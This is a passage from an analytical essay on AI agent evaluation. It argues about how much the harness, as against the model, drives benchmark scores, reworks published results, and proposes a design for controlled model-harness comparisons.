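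Zhu and colleagues' main analogy for a common harness is a wind tunnel, which fixes the air flow so that engineers can compare two wings. The analogy holds for agents only if the model that does better in the common harness also does better in other harnesses. As proof that their framework is feasible, they cite the general-purpose harness from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues report that switching from SWE-agent to that harness lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified Mini from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore leads GPT-5 by 22 points in both harnesses. But o4-mini's score falls by nearly 48 points, about 14 more than either of the other two, so its comparison with them depends on the harness.

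Zhu and colleagues also compare evaluation to a written exam and argue that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. GPT-5 is a counterexample, since it scored 12% but solves almost four times as many of the same tasks in SWE-agent. A team that relied on the 12% score would have rejected the model.

### Testing the claim that the harness matters more

Besides asking for disclosure, Zhang and colleagues claim that when tasks are long and models are about equally capable, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the model does. They support this with a theory and an experiment.

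The theory comes from control engineering, where a controller keeps a system on course by reacting to feedback. The harness is the controller. At each step it chooses which part of the agent's state to show the model, carries out the model's action and updates the state. Three quantities are meant to determine whether a long run succeeds:

- Stability means that the expected distance to the goal does not grow from one step to the next.
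- Context drift is how far the content of the context window has moved from where it started.
- Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three belong to the harness and not to the model. Their own definition of stability doesn't support this. If V is the distance to the goal and s is the agent's state, a run is stable when

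E[V(next s) | current s] ≤ V(current s)

The next state depends on the action the model chooses, so a better model can make an unstable run stable without any change to the harness. High drift isn't always a fault, because reading the right file also changes an agent's context. The team measured none of the three quantities in its experiment and has not run the stress test it designed for the theory. The theory is a useful way to describe what harness components do, but it is not evidence that they matter more than the model.

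For the experiment, the team built three harnesses and ran three models in each, twice, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal harness had no retries after tool failures and no compression of the history. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. These are the average pass rates:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
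| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance of a model's scores across harnesses averages 18.5 squared points, compared with 2.4 for a harness's scores across models. The team's headline figure is the ratio of the two, 7.8.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that in a complete grid the interaction between model and harness adds the same amount to both averages. Here that amount is 1.8, and subtracting it leaves 16.7 for the harness and 0.6 for the model. The harness effect is too large to be chance, but the team's choices largely determined the ratio. The team picked models that scored within a point of each other on a public coding leaderboard and built harnesses meant to differ in quality.

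All three harnesses also set tight limits of 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens of model output. The highest score in the table is 65.5%. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored about the same in mini-SWE-agent in Liu and Han's runs, with roughly 67% over their two task sets.

The evidence for changes in ranking is weaker. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three equally good models ranked by chance would produce 4.5 on average. The two runs of each model-harness pair never differed by more than a point. But two runs of 100 tasks would differ by almost 4 points on average at the noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, and chance alone would then produce more interaction between model and harness than the grid contains. The reversals are therefore convincing only if these models really are unusually consistent.

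Wang and colleagues ran a larger grid, testing five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials. Averaged over four types of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between reruns for 18%. Changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness in all four types. But when the analysis includes only three of the five models, the harness matters more than the model on one type, finding facts in long patient histories.

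These five models differ in ability, so the result doesn't refute a claim about comparable frontier models. But limiting the claim to comparable models makes the variance between them small almost by definition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no test of comparability independent of leaderboard scores, which depend on the harness.

If two models' scores differ by 3 points and changing the harness can move either score by 5, an uncontrolled comparison can't show which model is better.

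### How training ties a model to a harness

A common harness treats every model the same way, but some models may have trained in it. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four open models that their developers had fine-tuned for coding, along with the base models they came from. The SWE-Lego and Nebius models learned from records of agent runs in OpenHands, and the other two from different sources. These are the pass rates on SWE-bench Verified:

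| Harness | Qwen3-32B (base) | SWE-Lego | SERA | Nex-N1 | Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 52.6% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 25.2% | 49.7% |
| Claude Code | 23.2% | 44.2% | 33.4% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 46.0% |
| OpenCode | 18.4% | 8.4% | 35.8% | 26.2% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 8.0% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 15.6% | 14.0% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego loses 44 points in OpenCode, but that is because OpenCode can't parse the format of its tool calls. Thangarajah and colleagues report that the base models' scores vary far less across harnesses and conclude that fine-tuning creates the dependence on a harness.

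The table supports a weaker version of that conclusion. The base models' scores differ by 21.0 and 13.6 points across harnesses, compared with 28 to 44 for the fine-tuned models. But the base models start with lower scores, so they have less room to fall. Qwen3-32B's score falls by 72% from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, a larger relative drop than the Nebius model's 59%. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores also come from other teams' reports, so differences in set-up may have widened those models' gaps.

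Thangarajah and colleagues ran a cleaner test entirely themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs in Claude Code. The model's score rose 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Some of the gain carried over to the other harnesses, but most of it appeared only in the one used to produce the training data.

The choice of a common harness can therefore change which model ranks first. Among the four fine-tuned models in the table, SERA leads in OpenHands, Nex-N1 in Claude Code and SWE-Lego in mini-SWE-agent. The choice can even make training look harmful. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model run in mini-SWE-agent scored 34.7% on SWE-bench Lite before supervised fine-tuning and 24.7% after it. The fine-tuned version scored 35.0% in the harness developed alongside it.

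Not all training has this effect. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains a 30-billion-parameter model in two ways and runs both versions in an unfamiliar harness. The version fine-tuned on recorded runs produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the version trained with the paper's own method.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) proposes a compromise in which every model gets the same execution rules but each model family gets tools that suit its training. Scores from that study's harness matched or beat the developers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases. Suitable tools reduce the disadvantage to models that would otherwise have to use unfamiliar ones, but a gap between two models may then partly reflect how well the evaluator chose the tools.

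### An interaction worked out

WebPageBench, which checks web tasks against a site's event log, provides a compact example. Emelyanov and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in the same three harnesses:

| Harness | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 82.2% | 59.2% | +23.0 |
| browser-use | 71.1% | 70.4% | +0.7 |
| OpenHands | 57.2% | 62.5% | −5.3 |

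An evaluator who tested only with OpenManus would conclude that Gemini is far better, one who tested only with browser-use would call the models equal, and one who tested only with OpenHands would slightly prefer GPT-5.6 Luna.

The interaction is the change in Gemini's lead from one harness to another:

- OpenManus compared with browser-use: 23.0 − 0.7 = 22.3 points
- OpenManus compared with OpenHands: 23.0 − (−5.3) = 28.3 points
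- browser-use compared with OpenHands: 0.7 − (−5.3) = 6.0 points

Without an interaction, all three would be zero apart from chance. Gemini leads by 6.1 points on average, but its lead is not close to that in any of the three harnesses.

With one run per pair and an assumed flip rate of 20%, the standard error of each lead is 3.6 points, or 5.5 if only the 65 hand-written tasks count as independent. An interaction is the difference between two leads, so its standard error is √2 times as large, at 5.1 or 7.8 points. The 22.3-point interaction is almost three times even the larger standard error and is probably real. The 6.0-point interaction could be due to chance, and single runs aren't enough to tell which model is better in browser-use or OpenHands.

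OpenHands supplies only text, so comparisons with it change the observation space too.

A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scores 71.1% in OpenManus, 78.9% in browser-use and 45.4% in OpenHands. With it included, a different model scores highest in each harness. But DeepSeek received no screenshots in any harness, while the other two models received them in OpenManus and browser-use.

### Objections

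Nobody uses a model without a harness, so a buyer may not care how much each contributes. On WebPageBench, a buyer would compare the best available pairs: Gemini in OpenManus, which scored 82.2% for $17.88, and GPT-5.6 Luna in Ouroboros with fresh memory, which scored 79.6% for $6.69. Both position papers accept that this is the right comparison for choosing a product. However, a leaderboard of products shouldn't present its results as a ranking of models. Zhu and colleagues liken a product to a racing car and a model to its engine, and a ranking of cars doesn't rank their engines. A company that plans to put a new model into its own harness also needs to know how the two interact.

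Full grids can be expensive. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 to run 16 pairs on 54 benchmarks, while Zhang and colleagues paid $216 for their 1,800 attempts, or 12 cents each. A grid of three models and three harnesses, with three runs on each of 150 tasks, needs 4,050 attempts. That would cost about $490 at 12 cents per attempt, or $9,600 at $2.37, the cost per task of Webwright with GPT-5.4 on live websites.

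Evaluators can also use fewer tasks or harnesses. Shi and colleagues found that three representative tasks per benchmark nearly reproduced their ranking of all 16 pairs, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. That may be enough to compare models of very different ability, but not models of similar ability. Starace suggests rerunning a benchmark in just one alternative harness, which would show whether a score is sensitive to the choice of harness.

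Controlled comparisons may also matter less if capable models do equally well in any good harness. Liu and Han found that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent nearly tied on average, and in Ramp's tests the strongest Claude models lost little or nothing when given only a shell. Zhang and colleagues reply that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, but this is weak evidence because developers may add features for safety, cost or convenience. A stronger reply is that only controlled experiments could reveal these ties, and that Liu and Han also found gaps of 8 to 14 points for particular pairs. Where earlier evidence suggests a tie, a small check in a second harness may be enough.

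### A design for a controlled comparison

The right design depends on the question:

| Question | What to vary | What to keep the same | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | The model, in at least two harnesses | Harness versions, tasks and budgets | The gap between models in each harness |
| Which harness is better? | The harness, with at least two models | Model settings, tasks and budgets | The gap between harnesses for each model |
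| Which product is better? | The whole product, in its native harness | Tasks and limits on cost and time | Success and cost for each product version |

To answer questions about models or harnesses, the evaluator should run every model in every harness. A sensible set of harnesses includes a minimal one, each developer's native harness and one that none of the developers made. To support a claim about more than one benchmark, the evaluator has to run the same model-harness pairs on several. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) sets out the overlaps this requires. For example, an analyst can separate a harness's general quality from its fit with one benchmark only if that harness also ran on others.

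Each model-harness pair needs reruns, preferably at least three, and the evaluator should alternate between pairs so that a change at the provider doesn't affect only one of them. Measuring an interaction takes about twice as many runs as measuring a simple difference with the same precision. With 152 tasks and a 20% flip rate, a study needs five runs per pair for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two harnesses, and nine for the same chance of detecting a 5-point interaction.

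Every pair should attempt the same tasks, so that researchers can compare results task by task. Starace calculated margins of error by repeatedly drawing questions at random and keeping all attempts at a question together. Otherwise, three attempts at one question would count as three independent questions. Variants of the same task should stay together for the same reason.

Every pair should have the same token or money budget, counted the same way. Wang and colleagues sent every model call through a proxy that recorded the request, the reply and the token counts. Using a single counter for all harnesses prevents the accounting problems behind some published cost gaps. The report should give cost per attempt and per solved task, including failed attempts in both.

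The same verifier should grade every run. Recording separately whether the agent submitted an answer also helps. On two of the four task types in Wang and colleagues' study, the share of runs with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also separates genuine attempts from other runs, but warns that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the estimate. The overall score should therefore remain the main result.

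Before the main runs, the evaluator should test the adapters by checking that a reference solution passes and an untouched environment fails. Shi and colleagues also ran the same agent and model on each original benchmark and on their adapted version to check that the scores matched. Their later audit still found four tasks in which the adapter never triggered the events that the verifier was waiting for, so every agent timed out.

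Faults can also affect a single pair. Thangarajah and colleagues tried to include Codex but excluded it because it froze after 10 to 18 exchanges, even though their translation layer reported success on every call. If they had counted the frozen runs as failures, Codex would have scored zero. The evaluator should decide in advance which faults justify a retry. Starace's rule was to retry attempts that crashed or never ran, but never attempts that gave wrong answers.

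### Comparing three kinds of harness on one task

Coding, browser and computer-use harnesses differ by definition in their observation and action spaces, so comparing one harness of each kind can't separate the effect of those spaces from the effect of everything else in the harness. One solution is to keep the loop, the general instructions and the context management fixed and change only the two spaces, as Guan and colleagues did for three of their conditions. The other is to run at least two harnesses of each kind. Both solutions need at least two models that can read screenshots and call tools, since one model may have had more training on screens than the other.

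In the example where an agent raises the price of a blue mug in a web shop, the evaluator should first confirm, by hand or with a script, that the price can be changed through each interface. When a task is possible through only one interface, the evaluator should report it separately instead of dropping it, because real work includes such tasks.

The verifier must accept any legitimate route to the result. WebPageBench's event log would be unsuitable here because the pages write the events. A coding agent that changed the database directly would leave no event and fail, even if it set the right price. A database check alone would pass a run even if the public page still showed an outdated price. A fair check would read the database, load the public product page and confirm that no other product had changed.

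The evaluator also has to decide whether the coding agent may take the shortcut of writing to the database or must use the shop's programming interface, and enforce that choice through permissions, not just an instruction in the prompt.

Step limits would be especially misleading, since a single script can do the work of dozens of clicks. Limits on money and time apply to all three kinds of harness, but the time limit must be long enough for the slower screen-based agents. Adding a condition that offers all the interfaces at once would show whether the model chooses well among them.
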